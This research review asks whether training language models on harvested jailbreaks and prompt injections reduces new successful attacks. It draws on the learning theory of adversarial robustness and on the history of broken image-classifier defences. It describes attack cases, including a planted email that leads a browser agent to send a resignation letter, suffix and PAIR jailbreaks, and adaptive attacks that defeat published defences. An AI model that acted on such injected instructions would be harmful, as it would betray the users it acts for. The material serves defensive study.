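# Why collecting more attack examples may not reduce the rate of new successful attacks

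## Training a model on the attacks found against it

Companies that build large language models train them to refuse certain requests and to ignore instructions from anyone but the user and the developer. People keep finding inputs that get past this training. In adversarial training, developers collect these inputs and train the model on them, pairing each with the response the model should have given. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents (models that act for a user through tools such as a browser or an email account), describes combining automated attack-finding with adversarial training as common practice in industry and research. It is less clear whether doing more of this makes the next attack less likely to work.

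Training a language model on known attacks may not protect it against new ones. Fixing a bug in ordinary software generally leaves attackers one fewer to exploit, because the bug sits in particular lines of code and correcting them stops every input that relied on it. A language model has no such lines. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights so that the model responds better to the example attacks, and developers can learn only by testing whether the improvement covers a whole tactic or little more than a particular wording. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) write in *GPT-Red*, an account of OpenAI's automated attacker, that attack datasets are small enough for models to overfit quickly to the patterns in them while staying vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

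Training a model on known attacks can also make it more vulnerable to other attacks. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an experiment from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) in which researchers added machine-generated attacks to a model's training, most of them built on two templates. The success rate of an attack family (a group of attacks that use the same tactic) absent from that training then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. *AutoPI* also reports that when Anthropic trained Claude to recognize instructions planted in tool output, early versions became more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user pasted in. The rise of five percentage points is small and comes from one experiment, and nobody has shown that this happens often.

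### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and adversarial examples

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer trains a homework helper never to swear. If a pupil asks for a scene from a play about an angry sailor, and the model fills the sailor's lines with swear words, the pupil's request is a jailbreak.

In that case the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection the user is the victim. Someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make the model act against the user's intent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) includes a demonstration with the company's browser agent. An attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the planted email and sends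 the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

An "adversarial example" is any input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The term is older and broader than "jailbreak" or "prompt injection". For example, someone can change the pixels in a photograph of a cat too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that an image classifier labels it a bus. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) regard jailbreaks and prompt injections as instances of the same problem that researchers have studied in image classifiers for a decade, so the results from that research are relevant to language models too.

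### The collection cycle

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google collects attacks on Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other office products. New attacks come from four sources: human red teams (specialists who attack a product on its maker's behalf), automated red teams, outside researchers who earn rewards for reporting flaws, and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack, check that it is not a duplicate, label it by technique and impact, and assign someone to deal with it. The result is a harvested corpus, a stored collection of attacks that have worked.

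OpenAI relies heavily on automation for the first step. It used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success, to train a language model to attack its browser agent. The attacking model drafts an injection, sends it to a simulator, gets back a full trace of what the agent would have done, and revises the draft before trying again. The trace includes the agent's reasoning, which outsiders cannot see, and OpenAI hopes this access will let it find attacks before criminals do.

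A model trained on a single collected attack may learn to recognize only that text, so developers have a language model write variants. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of adding these variants. The researchers took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, made 1,000 attempts at generating variants of each, and trained an input filter on the results. About 12% of test attacks got through when the filter was trained on the original examples alone, compared with about 1.3% when it was trained with all the variants.

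Developers can retrain the model itself or an input filter like the one Peng and colleagues used, a separate model that reads each input first and blocks whatever it classifies as an attack. Google retrains both. For urgent cases, it also adds fixed rules, which take effect sooner than retraining.

Google then tests the new defence by running simulated attacks against its products with the defence switched on and with it switched off, and comparing the results. Gavish explains that the team divides its generated variants into a training set and a validation set, so the filter is scored on examples it has never seen. But both sets come from the same catalogue, so a good score is evidence that the filter has learned the catalogued tactics and much weaker evidence that it will stop a tactic nobody has catalogued yet.

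Finally, the developer releases the updated model, attackers target it, and the developer uses their successful attacks in the next round of training. OpenAI had completed one such round by December 2025, when it reported that its automated attacker had found a new class of injections and that every Atlas user now had an agent trained against them.

### What the tests measure

Replaying the corpus against the retrained model tests it with static attacks, which are fixed in advance. An adaptive attack is one that someone designs or optimizes against the particular defence it faces. Withheld attacks are those that developers keep out of training and use only for testing. It is easy to overestimate what they show about the model's robustness, because most of them are static too. They are new to the model, but their writers usually had no chance to practise on the retrained version.

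New attacks also differ in how far they are from the training data. Peng and colleagues tested their filter on new attacks that used the same strategies as the training attacks and on attacks that used altered strategies, such as disguising a harmful request in a different code. The filter cut the success rate of the first group by a factor of more than 240 and of the second by a factor of more than 15. The second reduction is still large, but it is much smaller than the first, even though the altered attacks were close to the training data. The experimenters also chose the alterations beforehand, without seeing what the filter let through.

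Attackers who can adapt to a defence generally do better. SecurityWeek reported that adaptive attacks raised the success rate against the defences of Google's Gemini 2.0 in 16 of 24 cases. Nasr and colleagues got past twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Anthropic warns in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Damianakis and Psounis quote, that "fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security".

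Any such result holds only under a particular threat model, a statement of what the attacker may change, what it knows and what resources it has. OpenAI's automated attacker, for example, may alter one tool response or a few unprotected files. It typically sees the user's latest message and gets a limited number of practice runs against the model. The setting can also have a very large effect on the success rate. VentureBeat compared figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, prompt injections failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

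"Attack success rate" can mean the share of attempts that work, or the share of targets (such as harmful requests or test scenarios) on which at least one attempt works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that most published figures use the second meaning. That rate rises with the number of attempts per target. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 1% and *k* is 392, the number of attempts in one study the paper examined, this chance is 98%. A developer could therefore correctly report a rate of either 1% or 98% for the same model.

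Real targets vary more in difficulty. If each attempt on the Opus 4.6 scenarios had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 15 attempts would have been enough to break about 95% of them, but 200 attempts broke only 78.6%. Some scenarios must have been far harder than others, which the average success rate doesn't show.

Scoring adds its own error, because another model usually judges whether an attack worked. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's outputs. The judge overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Comparing a model before and after retraining can have the same problem if retraining changes the style of its answers.

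A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so a fall in successful attacks might mean only that the model has become less useful. Evaluations therefore have to report over-refusal, a model's refusal of harmless requests, alongside the success rate. Peng and colleagues measured over-refusal on a public collection of ordinary user queries and set their best filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate at its previous level.

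### Three quantities that come apart

People may call a model safer from attack because previously collected attacks succeed less often, because new attempts succeed less often, or because the first new successful attack takes more effort to find. These measures are often confused, but they can give very different results, as a hypothetical example shows.

A developer has stored 200 attacks, all of which work on the current model because the corpus only includes successful attacks. Outsiders make 1,000 new attempts, mostly rewordings of well-known prompts that take two minutes each, and 50 succeed. At that rate, an attacker needs an average of 20 attempts, or 40 minutes, to get a first success. After the developer retrains the model, the stored attacks and rewordings of them all fail. Attackers switch to tactics that aren't in the corpus, which take 20 minutes per attempt, and 45 of their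 next 1,000 attempts succeed.

| Invented figures | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of stored attacks | 100% (200 of 200) | 0% (0 of 200) |
| Success rate of fresh attempts | 5% (50 of 1,000) | 4.5% (45 of 1,000) |
| Average effort to the first new success | 40 minutes | about 7.4 hours |

Retraining helps a lot against attackers who have little time. Their first thousand attempts took about 33 hours. After retraining, they can make only 100 attempts in 33 hours, and four or five succeed, compared with 50 before. But attacks are easy to copy, so an attack that takes one patient person 7.4 hours to find can be used by thousands of others until the developer collects it too. An attacker with a good program also doesn't need to spend hours. The automated attacker that Damianakis and Psounis built uses about 0.6 seconds of GPU time per attempt against a mid-sized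 open model.

OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like online fraud, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and its goal is mostly to keep increasing the effort an attack takes. That goal is reasonable, but a falling success rate on stored attacks is poor evidence that new attacks are taking more effort.

### Exhaustion, diminishing returns and displacement

If developers repeat this cycle many times, the attacks may run out. Evidence for this would be a search that keeps its full budget, adapts freely to each new version of the model, and still finds nothing new. The system in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* keeps an archive of attack strategies that grows only when the search finds a working strategy that the stored ones do not already explain. If the archive stayed the same size through many rounds of such searching, that would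 be a sign that the attacks had run out.

It could also be a sign of a narrow search. When Wallace and colleagues trained their attacker against a single defending model, it often settled on one small class of strategies. Damianakis and Psounis compared two ways of spending up to 529 attempts on each test scenario. Refining one strong starting attack broke 67.0% of the scenarios, using 20 of the 34 techniques in their catalogue. Working through the catalogue broke 42.9% but used 31 techniques. The first search therefore missed at least eleven techniques that worked, despite its higher success rate.

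Under diminishing returns, new attacks keep turning up, and each batch of training examples helps less than the one before. A developer can test for this by adding batches of equal size and, after each one, measuring the success rate of fresh adaptive attacks under the same threat model and budget. If the rate falls from 20% to 10%, 5% and then 2.5%, the gains shrink in percentage points, but each batch still halves the risk, and enough batches would make it negligible. If the rate falls from 20% to 12%, 9% and then 8%, it is leveling off well above zero, and more of the same data will not bring it close to zero.

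Displacement means that attackers move from blocked attacks to others that still work. Overall success rates cannot reveal it, so successes have to be sorted by family before and after the update. The sign of displacement is a rise in the number of attempts and successes in families that the update did not touch. A rise in those families' share of successes is not enough, because blocking one family automatically raises every other family's share of what remains. Wallace and colleagues saw a version of displacement when they trained an attacking and a defending model against each other. The attacker found a strategy, its success rate dipped as the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to a new approach.

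More than one of these explanations can be true at once. In the invented example, the developer exhausted the rewordings and also pushed attackers to other tactics. But the drop from 5% to 4.5% would look the same if the attackers had never changed tactics and the training had done very little.

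## What theory says about learning from a finite set of attacks

### The worst case and the list

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a formula that much later work has adopted:

minimize over *θ* the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ the maximum over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

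The input *x* is an ordinary one, such as a photograph, and *y* is its correct answer. An attacker adds a change *δ* to the input. The set *S* contains every change that the threat model allows, for instance shifting the brightness of each pixel by at most 3%. The loss *L* measures how wrong the answer is when the model's weights are *θ*. The maximum inside the brackets is the largest loss the attacker can cause with an allowed change. The minimum outside means that the developer chooses weights to make this largest loss as small as possible, on average over all the inputs the model will receive.

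If a developer gets the value of this min-max objective close to zero, almost no allowed attack works, including attacks nobody has tried, because the maximum covers everything in *S*.

A developer who trains on a harvested corpus of *n* attacks *a*₁ to *aₙ* minimizes something else:

minimize over *θ* the average over *i* = 1 to *n* of *L*(*θ*, *aᵢ*, *yᵢ*)

Training on a stored list of attacks drops the maximum over all possible attacks, and with it the guarantee about the worst case. A stored attack can't do more damage than the worst possible attack on the same request, so the loss on the list is a lower limit on the worst-case loss for those requests, not an upper limit. For example, a model that memorized 10,000 stored attacks and refused exactly those texts would have zero loss on the list, yet an attacker could get past it by adding a comma. Real training usually generalizes better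 than a lookup table, but minimizing the loss on the list doesn't require it to.

In practice the contrast is less sharp, because nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, a step-by-step search for a damaging change, so they also trained on a finite number of attacks that the search found. But they repeated the search on the current weights, so the attacks changed as the model learned. The collection cycle does something similar much more slowly, with one new search per release, and its protection is limited by how well people and programs search.

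For a language model, *S* becomes a set of jailbreak prompts for each harmful request. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gives the usual form of the objective. One part of the loss makes the safe response more likely and the harmful one less likely under the worst prompt in the set. Another part guards against over-refusal by keeping the model's answers to ordinary requests good.

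The harder problem is that nobody can write down *S* for text. For images, small pixel changes are a sensible choice of *S*, because a picture of a cat still shows a cat after a 3% change in brightness. A harmful request can be translated, paraphrased or put into a story and still be harmful, and no simple measure of distance covers all of these changes. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) also notes that training against text attacks takes a lot of computation, because each attack has to test many candidate prompts and a developer would have to repeat that inside the training loop.

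The average in the formula is also a problem. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that existing methods minimize the loss on their training prompts but cover the range of possible prompts poorly. They say this is why adversarially trained models still fail when someone merely translates a request or puts it into the past tense. They propose generating many more varied prompts with a second model and searching for attacks around each.

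Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, separate these two ways of falling short. The difference between the loss a developer measures in training and the loss that real attackers will cause is the sum of two gaps:

- The sample gap is the difference between the training examples and all other inputs, under the same kinds of attack.
- The threat-model gap is the difference between the kinds of attack used in training and the kinds that real attackers use.

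More examples of familiar attacks can shrink the sample gap to almost nothing and leave the threat-model gap as wide as before.

### How many examples robustness needs

Closing the sample gap alone can take many more examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple artificial problem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Each data point is a list of *d* numbers and belongs to class +1 or class −1 with equal probability. Points of class +1 scatter around a center *μ*, and points of class −1 around the opposite point −*μ*, with the same bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise in every coordinate. A typical coordinate of *μ* is about 1 in size, while the noise in each coordinate is of the order of *d*^(1/4), or roughly 10 when *d* = 10,000. The class is therefore very hard to tell from one coordinate, but it can be identified almost perfectly from all 10,000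 together.

An ordinary learner needs only one labeled example in this setting. It uses that example as its estimate of the center and assigns each new point to the nearer side. With high probability, it misclassifies at most 1% of new points.

Now an attacker may shift every coordinate of a new point by up to *ε*. If *ε* is at most ¼ and not extremely small, a learner that averages some constant times *ε*²√*d* examples can again keep its error at 1%. The main theorem is that no learner can do much better. With fewer than about *ε*²√*d* / log *d* examples, every learning method, regardless of model size or computing power, has an expected error under attack of at least ½(1 − 1/*d*), which is close to random guessing.

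For a fixed *ε*, the number of examples needed for robust learning therefore grows roughly with the square root of the dimension *d*, while ordinary learning still needs only one. Increasing the size of color images from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 multiplies *d* by 49. If images behaved like this model, robust learning would then need about seven times as many examples.

The proof relies on the fact that a few noisy examples give little information about the center *μ*. When data are scarce, the learner's best estimate of *μ* has small coordinates. The attacker can compute the same estimate, subtract it from every point of class +1 and add it to every point of class −1. If no coordinate of the estimate is larger than *ε*, the threat model allows this shift, and the learner then has no information that distinguishes the two classes. With more examples, the coordinates of the estimate approach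 their true size of about 1, and a shift of *ε* can no longer cancel them.

The examples in this theorem are ordinary labeled data, not attacks, and the learner knows from the start exactly what the attacker may do. The theorem shows that even complete knowledge of the threat model is not enough when ordinary data are scarce. It doesn't give the number of jailbreaks a developer has to collect.

The extra data don't need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved this for the same Gaussian model in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. The learner trains on the few labeled examples, uses the result to label a large unlabeled set, and then trains on that set. When they added 500,000 unlabeled images to a standard set of 50,000 labeled ones, accuracy under attack rose more than five percentage points above the previous best. This fits Hu and colleagues' view that language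 models lack coverage of ordinary ways to phrase a request. More known attacks would not necessarily provide that coverage.

The size of the penalty also depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second artificial problem in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1. A model that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer value undoes any shift smaller than 1, so robust learning, like ordinary learning, needs only one example. Rounding also helped on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but it made no significant difference on color photographs.

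None of this transfers directly to language models. The attacker in the theorem changes each number slightly, whereas a jailbreak can rewrite a whole text. The theorem also assumes that the learner must handle almost any center and doesn't know in advance where it is likely to be. Schmidt and colleagues note that a learner with good prior information might get around the limit, and a language model has already learned from a huge amount of text when its safety training begins. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers on how training data affect robustness and found the same limitation throughout the field, with most proofs assuming simple synthetic data and most experiments using only images.

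In the Gaussian model, enough data does produce a robust classifier, and the amount needed grows more slowly than the dimension, so the theorem does not show that robustness is impossible.

### Short suffixes that protect against long ones

The threat-model gap can also be smaller than expected. In a suffix attack, a program searches for a string of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) that makes the model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. Longer suffixes tend to work better, but finding them during training takes more time and memory. In the NeurIPS paper *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) asked how long the training suffixes have to be.

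Their proof concerns a very simplified transformer, with one layer and no nonlinear steps. Its prompt consists of *N* worked examples of a regression problem, each a point and its value, followed by a new point whose value the model has to predict. The attacker appends *M* further examples and may shift each of their points by a limited distance. If the developer trains against *M*_train such examples and the attacker later uses *M*_test, the prediction error is at most of the order of

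*d* + *d*²/*N* + *N*² · *M*_test² / *M*_train⁴

Only the last term, *N*²(√*M*_test / *M*_train)⁴, depends on the length of the attack. If attackers use suffixes four times as long, the developer has to double the length of the training suffixes to keep this term constant. In general, training on suffixes of a length proportional to √*M* is enough against attack suffixes of length *M*.

This result concerns growth rates and gives only a weak guarantee. The full bound includes a constant term equal to four times the error of a model that ignores the prompt and always predicts zero. The proof also assumes that the attack is not much longer than the original prompt and that training minimizes a stand-in for the true loss. The evidence for real language models therefore comes mostly from the experiments.

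Fu and colleagues trained five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters against suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens found by GCG, a search method that uses the model's gradients to choose tokens. They then attacked the models with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens and measured the success rate on 100 harmful requests. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the rate by at least 30% in every setting, including attacks with 120 tokens. When GCG was also the test attack, the success rate rose with √*M*_test / *M*_train, where *M*_test and *M*_train are the suffix lengths in testing and training. The correlation was above 0.7 on all five models. Training on 50-token suffixes took around 20 hours, compared with 12 to 14 hours for 20-token ones.

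Results were less regular for attacks the models had not trained on. Two other suffix methods almost never worked after training. Two more followed the predicted pattern on some models but not others. Fu and colleagues suggest this may be because training on a single method generalizes poorly.

They also tried two attacks that use no suffix, on two of the models. DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, had worked on 76% of requests to Vicuna and 89% of requests to Qwen. After training on 20-token suffixes it worked on none. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, behaved differently:

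| Success rate of PAIR (share of requests) | No adversarial training | 5-token suffixes | 20-token suffixes | 50-token suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84% | 53% | 42% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 20% | 25% | 26% |

Training on even the shortest suffixes gave a lot of protection against PAIR, and training on longer ones did not consistently add to it. More training on one kind of attack had stopped helping against a different kind, even though one request in four still got through on the better model. The models also became somewhat less useful, though judges still rated their answers about as good as those of an older reference model. That comparison used ordinary instructions, so it may miss over-refusal of questions that only sound dangerous. Such over-refusal could account for some of the drop in successful attacks.

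Work on image classifiers by Dai and colleagues partly explains why training on suffixes might protect against a fictional frame. They treat a model as two parts, one that turns the input into a list of internal features and one that classifies those features. They proved that the threat-model gap is at most a constant times how far the unfamiliar attacks can move the features. If two attacks look different to a person but both work by shifting the same features, training that holds those features steady will stop both, but it won't affect an attack that works through other features. A developer can't measure how far an unknown attack will move the features, so the theorem is more useful for explaining generalization than for predicting it.

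Fu and Wang found a related effect for continuous adversarial training, which takes less computation than training on attacks made of real tokens. The attacker instead changes the numbers that represent each token, which no user could do by typing. In a simplified model, they proved that allowing larger changes in training lowers the bound on the error from attacks on the actual input, so training on these artificial attacks can also protect against real ones.

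### How many attacks have to succeed first

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) analyze a setting very close to the collection cycle. The learner has no information about what attackers can do. After each successful attack, it receives the attack and the correct answer, then updates. They ask how many attacks can succeed in total over unlimited time.

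If some rule available to the learner resists every attack, the total number of mistakes need not exceed the Littlestone dimension. This is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner when the learner is told the right answer after each one. The Littlestone dimension depends on how much the learner can infer about other cases from one mistake. Suppose 1,024 inputs lie on a scale from harmless to dangerous, and the right rule is to refuse everything beyond some unknown cutoff. A learner that always guesses that the cutoff is in the middle of the remaining range halves that range with every mistake, so it makes at most ten mistakes. If each input instead needs its own decision, and the learner learns nothing about the others from it, an opponent can force 1,024 mistakes.

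In theory, the successful attacks eventually run out, but their number can be extremely large. A model with ten billion weights of 16 bits each has at most 2 to the power of 160 billion possible settings. A learner that rules out half of the remaining settings with each mistake would make at most 160 billion mistakes. This bound is too large to be of practical use, and real training doesn't search through settings that way. Montasser and colleagues also proved that a minimum number of successful attacks is unavoidable, even for a learner with unlimited ordinary data.

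The more common practice is to train a model against an attacker first and release it afterwards. If that attacker is imperfect, the guarantee covers only future attacks by the same attacker, and a stronger one may do far better.

### A worked example with 1,000 attack types

A small calculation shows how much the success rate of new attacks depends on what each patch teaches the model. Suppose there are 1,000 types of attack, and attackers use the type of rank *r* with a frequency proportional to 1/*r*. The most common type is then used twice as often as the second and 1,000 times as often as the last. The developer patches types in order of popularity. Each patch blocks one type completely and nothing else, and every attempt with an unpatched type works.

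Patching the *k* most common attack types leaves a share of 1 − *H*(*k*)/*H*(1000) of attempts still working, where *H*(*k*) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*. *H*(1000) is about 7.49, *H*(100) about 5.19 and *H*(500) about 6.79, so blocking the top 100 types leaves 31% of attempts working, and blocking the top 500 leaves 9%. The first patch stops 13% of all attempts, the hundredth 0.13%, and the five-hundredth 0.03%.

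The effect of patching on an attacker depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who draws types at random, with the same frequencies as before, needs about 3 tries on average after 100 patches and about 11 after 500. One who works down the list from the most popular type needs 101 tries after 100 patches and 501 after 500. One who knows an open type succeeds at once in both cases, and 500 types are still open after the 500th patch. The 9% average success rate also assumes that attackers keep trying blocked types. If they learn to avoid those, their success rate goes back up without anyone inventing a new attack.

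The results change a great deal if a patch also blocks related types. In one version, each patch has an independent 1% chance of blocking each other type. In another, the types form 100 families of ten with neighboring ranks, and one patch blocks a whole family.

| Share of attempts that still work | Patch blocks one type only | Patch also has a 1% chance of blocking each other type | Patch blocks a family of ten |
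|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 patches | 61% | 55% | 31% |
| After 50 patches | 40% | 24% | 9% |
| After 100 patches | 31% | 11% | 0% |
| After 500 patches | 9% | 0.06% | 0% |

If the attack types fall into families, 100 patches close all of them. If each patch instead has a 1% chance of also closing each other type, 100 patches leave about 330 types open instead of 900, and a random attacker needs about 9 tries instead of 3. After 500 patches, random attempts almost never work. But an average of about three types are still open, with a 96% chance that at least one is, and an attacker who knows of an open type still succeeds on the first try.

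The results for PAIR suggest that real protection is less even than in either version, with patches working well against some types and only partly against others. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 types, at every twentieth rank, can each be blocked only by their own patch. Once the developer has blocked the other 950, 3% of attempts still work, and a random attacker needs about 33 tries. More examples of those 950 types won't lower the success rate. The developer has to find the 50 one at a time, and the rarest of them makes up only about one attempt in 7,500. A real developer also doesn't know how long the list of types is, although statistical methods such as Good-Turing estimation can help to judge how much of it is still unseen.

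The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a patch makes other attacks more likely to work. It fixes the list at 1,000 types, but real attackers can add new ones.

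## The record of adversarial training in image classifiers

Image classifiers have the longest record of adversarial training, and the results are easy to compare because most papers use the same pictures and the same threat model. The pictures come from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny color photographs in ten classes. The threat model lets the attacker change each color value of each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which a person barely notices. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, an undefended network correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered test pictures and none of the attacked ones.

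### Attacks that were too easy to learn

Early adversarial training often used a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method. The attack first computes the gradient of the loss, a list of numbers that shows whether slightly raising each color value in the picture would make the network's answer worse or better. It then shifts every value by the full permitted amount in whichever direction makes the answer worse.

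A one-step attack takes little computation, but the gradient it follows is accurate only close to the original picture, so a large shift can have a quite different effect from the one predicted. Each picture also yields just one such attack for a given set of weights. Mądry and colleagues found that a network trained on one-step attacks with larger shifts overfit to this "very restricted set" of examples, did poorly on ordinary pictures, and had no resistance to attacks that take several steps. With small shifts, the loss changes almost linearly, and one-step attacks were a reasonable substitute for stronger ones.

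*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a case in which one-step training failed completely. It tested the training with AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. When the attacker could change each value by up to 2, the network labeled 74.72% of attacked pictures correctly. At a limit of 12 it labeled 0.00% correctly, although it still got 80.23% of unaltered pictures right. Two modified one-step methods did better at the same limit, with 30% and 32%. But both were less accurate on unaltered pictures than the version that failed, so a developer who compared only that accuracy would have chosen the failed version.

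Training on attacks stored in advance also worked poorly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined cascade adversarial training. Its developers attacked one network with a strong multi-step search, then added the resulting pictures to the training data for a second network. To save time, they used only one-step attacks while training the second network. When attacks could change each pixel value by at most about 4 out of 255, the second network classified 16% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with over 70% for a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method.

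This is image research's closest parallel to training on collected attacks. The stored attacks exploited the first network's weak points, and the second network could have different ones. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of storing attacks, because the method also used one-step attacks and added an extra term to the loss.

### Fresh attacks at every training step

Mądry and colleagues generated new attacks inside the training loop with a multi-step search, projected gradient descent (PGD). On CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

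1. Take a training picture and add a small random change within the limit of 8.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the network's current weights.
3. Move every color value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any value is now more than 8 away from the original picture, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search has taken seven steps.
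6. Train the network on the resulting picture with its correct label, then attack the next batch using the updated weights.

As a formula, each step of the search is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇*L*) )

where *α* is the step size, ∇*L* is the gradient with respect to the picture, and Π is the projection.

The search only approximates the maximum in the min-max objective, so it could miss much worse attacks. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at many different altered pictures, but the losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network able to resist PGD would resist any attack that relies only on gradients.

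The network also has to be large enough. Small networks trained against PGD gave up and assigned every picture to the same class, even though they could learn to classify unaltered pictures well. For the main CIFAR-10 result, Mądry and colleagues used a network ten times wider than the standard one. Its accuracy depended heavily on which network the attacker had used to prepare the attack:

| Attack on the trained CIFAR-10 network | Pictures labeled correctly |
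|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| PGD, prepared on a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| PGD, prepared on a separate copy with adversarial training | 64.2% |
| One-step attack on the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD on the network itself, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD on the network itself, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Replaying attacks that had worked on an undefended network lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, while attacking the trained network directly lowered it by more than 40. A developer who tested only with replayed attacks would have thought the problem nearly solved.

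AutoAttack, a later attack, lowers the 45.8% accuracy only slightly, to 44.04% on RobustBench's copy of the network. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the same training method kept accuracy above 89% under the strongest attack Mądry and colleagues tried.

### Two rounds of broken defences

Most other defences of the period failed. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, all of which were claimed to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient useless to an attacker, so a search like PGD got stuck, but the damaging pictures still existed. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The other two, PGD training and cascade adversarial training, met their published claims against these attacks,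 though the claims for cascade adversarial training were much weaker.

One of the broken defences randomly resized each picture and padded its edges before classifying it. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and thought that searching over more of the random variations was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over the random variations.

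Another defence, thermometer encoding, replaced each color value with a string of ones and zeros, which left attacks no gradient to follow. Its developers combined it with adversarial training against an attack they had designed for the encoding, and reported 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure with the original attack, then used a smooth approximation of the encoding to recover a usable gradient. Accuracy dropped to 30%, well below what PGD training achieves without the encoding. The network had learned to resist a weak attack, and its score against that attack was a poor guide to how it would perform against stronger ones.

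After this, researchers tested their defences more carefully. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team chose thirteen recent defences from the main machine learning conferences and circumvented all of them. Most added no robustness, with accuracy falling to the level of a baseline model. The paper covers every defence the team selected, so the result doesn't come from leaving out failed attacks.

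Several of the thirteen defenses combined adversarial training with another technique. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the developers had trained against an attack that often failed to find images that would fool the classifier.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting attacked inputs. Across the three studies, 30 of 32 defences failed at least in part, and the two that did not were both forms of adversarial training. The studies did not sample defences at random, so this proportion is not an estimate of how often defences fail in general. The failures do show that a developer's own test is a poor guide to whether a defence works, even when the developer has tried to adapt the attack.

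Adaptive attacks can now be partly automated, though Tramèr and colleagues thought they could not be, since each defence had needed its own approach. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark in which AI agents try to break published image defences, the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of real-world defences and 87% of simplified ones written as exercises. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real ones by itself, compared with 13% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. AI agents have improved a lot since then, so those numbers probably underestimate what an automated attacker can do now.

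### From 44% to 75%

Adversarial training has kept improving within the fixed threat model. The table lists some of the leading results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Year | Main change | Attacked pictures right | Unaltered pictures right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Projected gradient descent | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| 2019 | 500,000 extra unlabeled pictures | 59.5% | 89.7% |
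| 2020 | A larger network | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic pictures | 70.7% | 93.3% |
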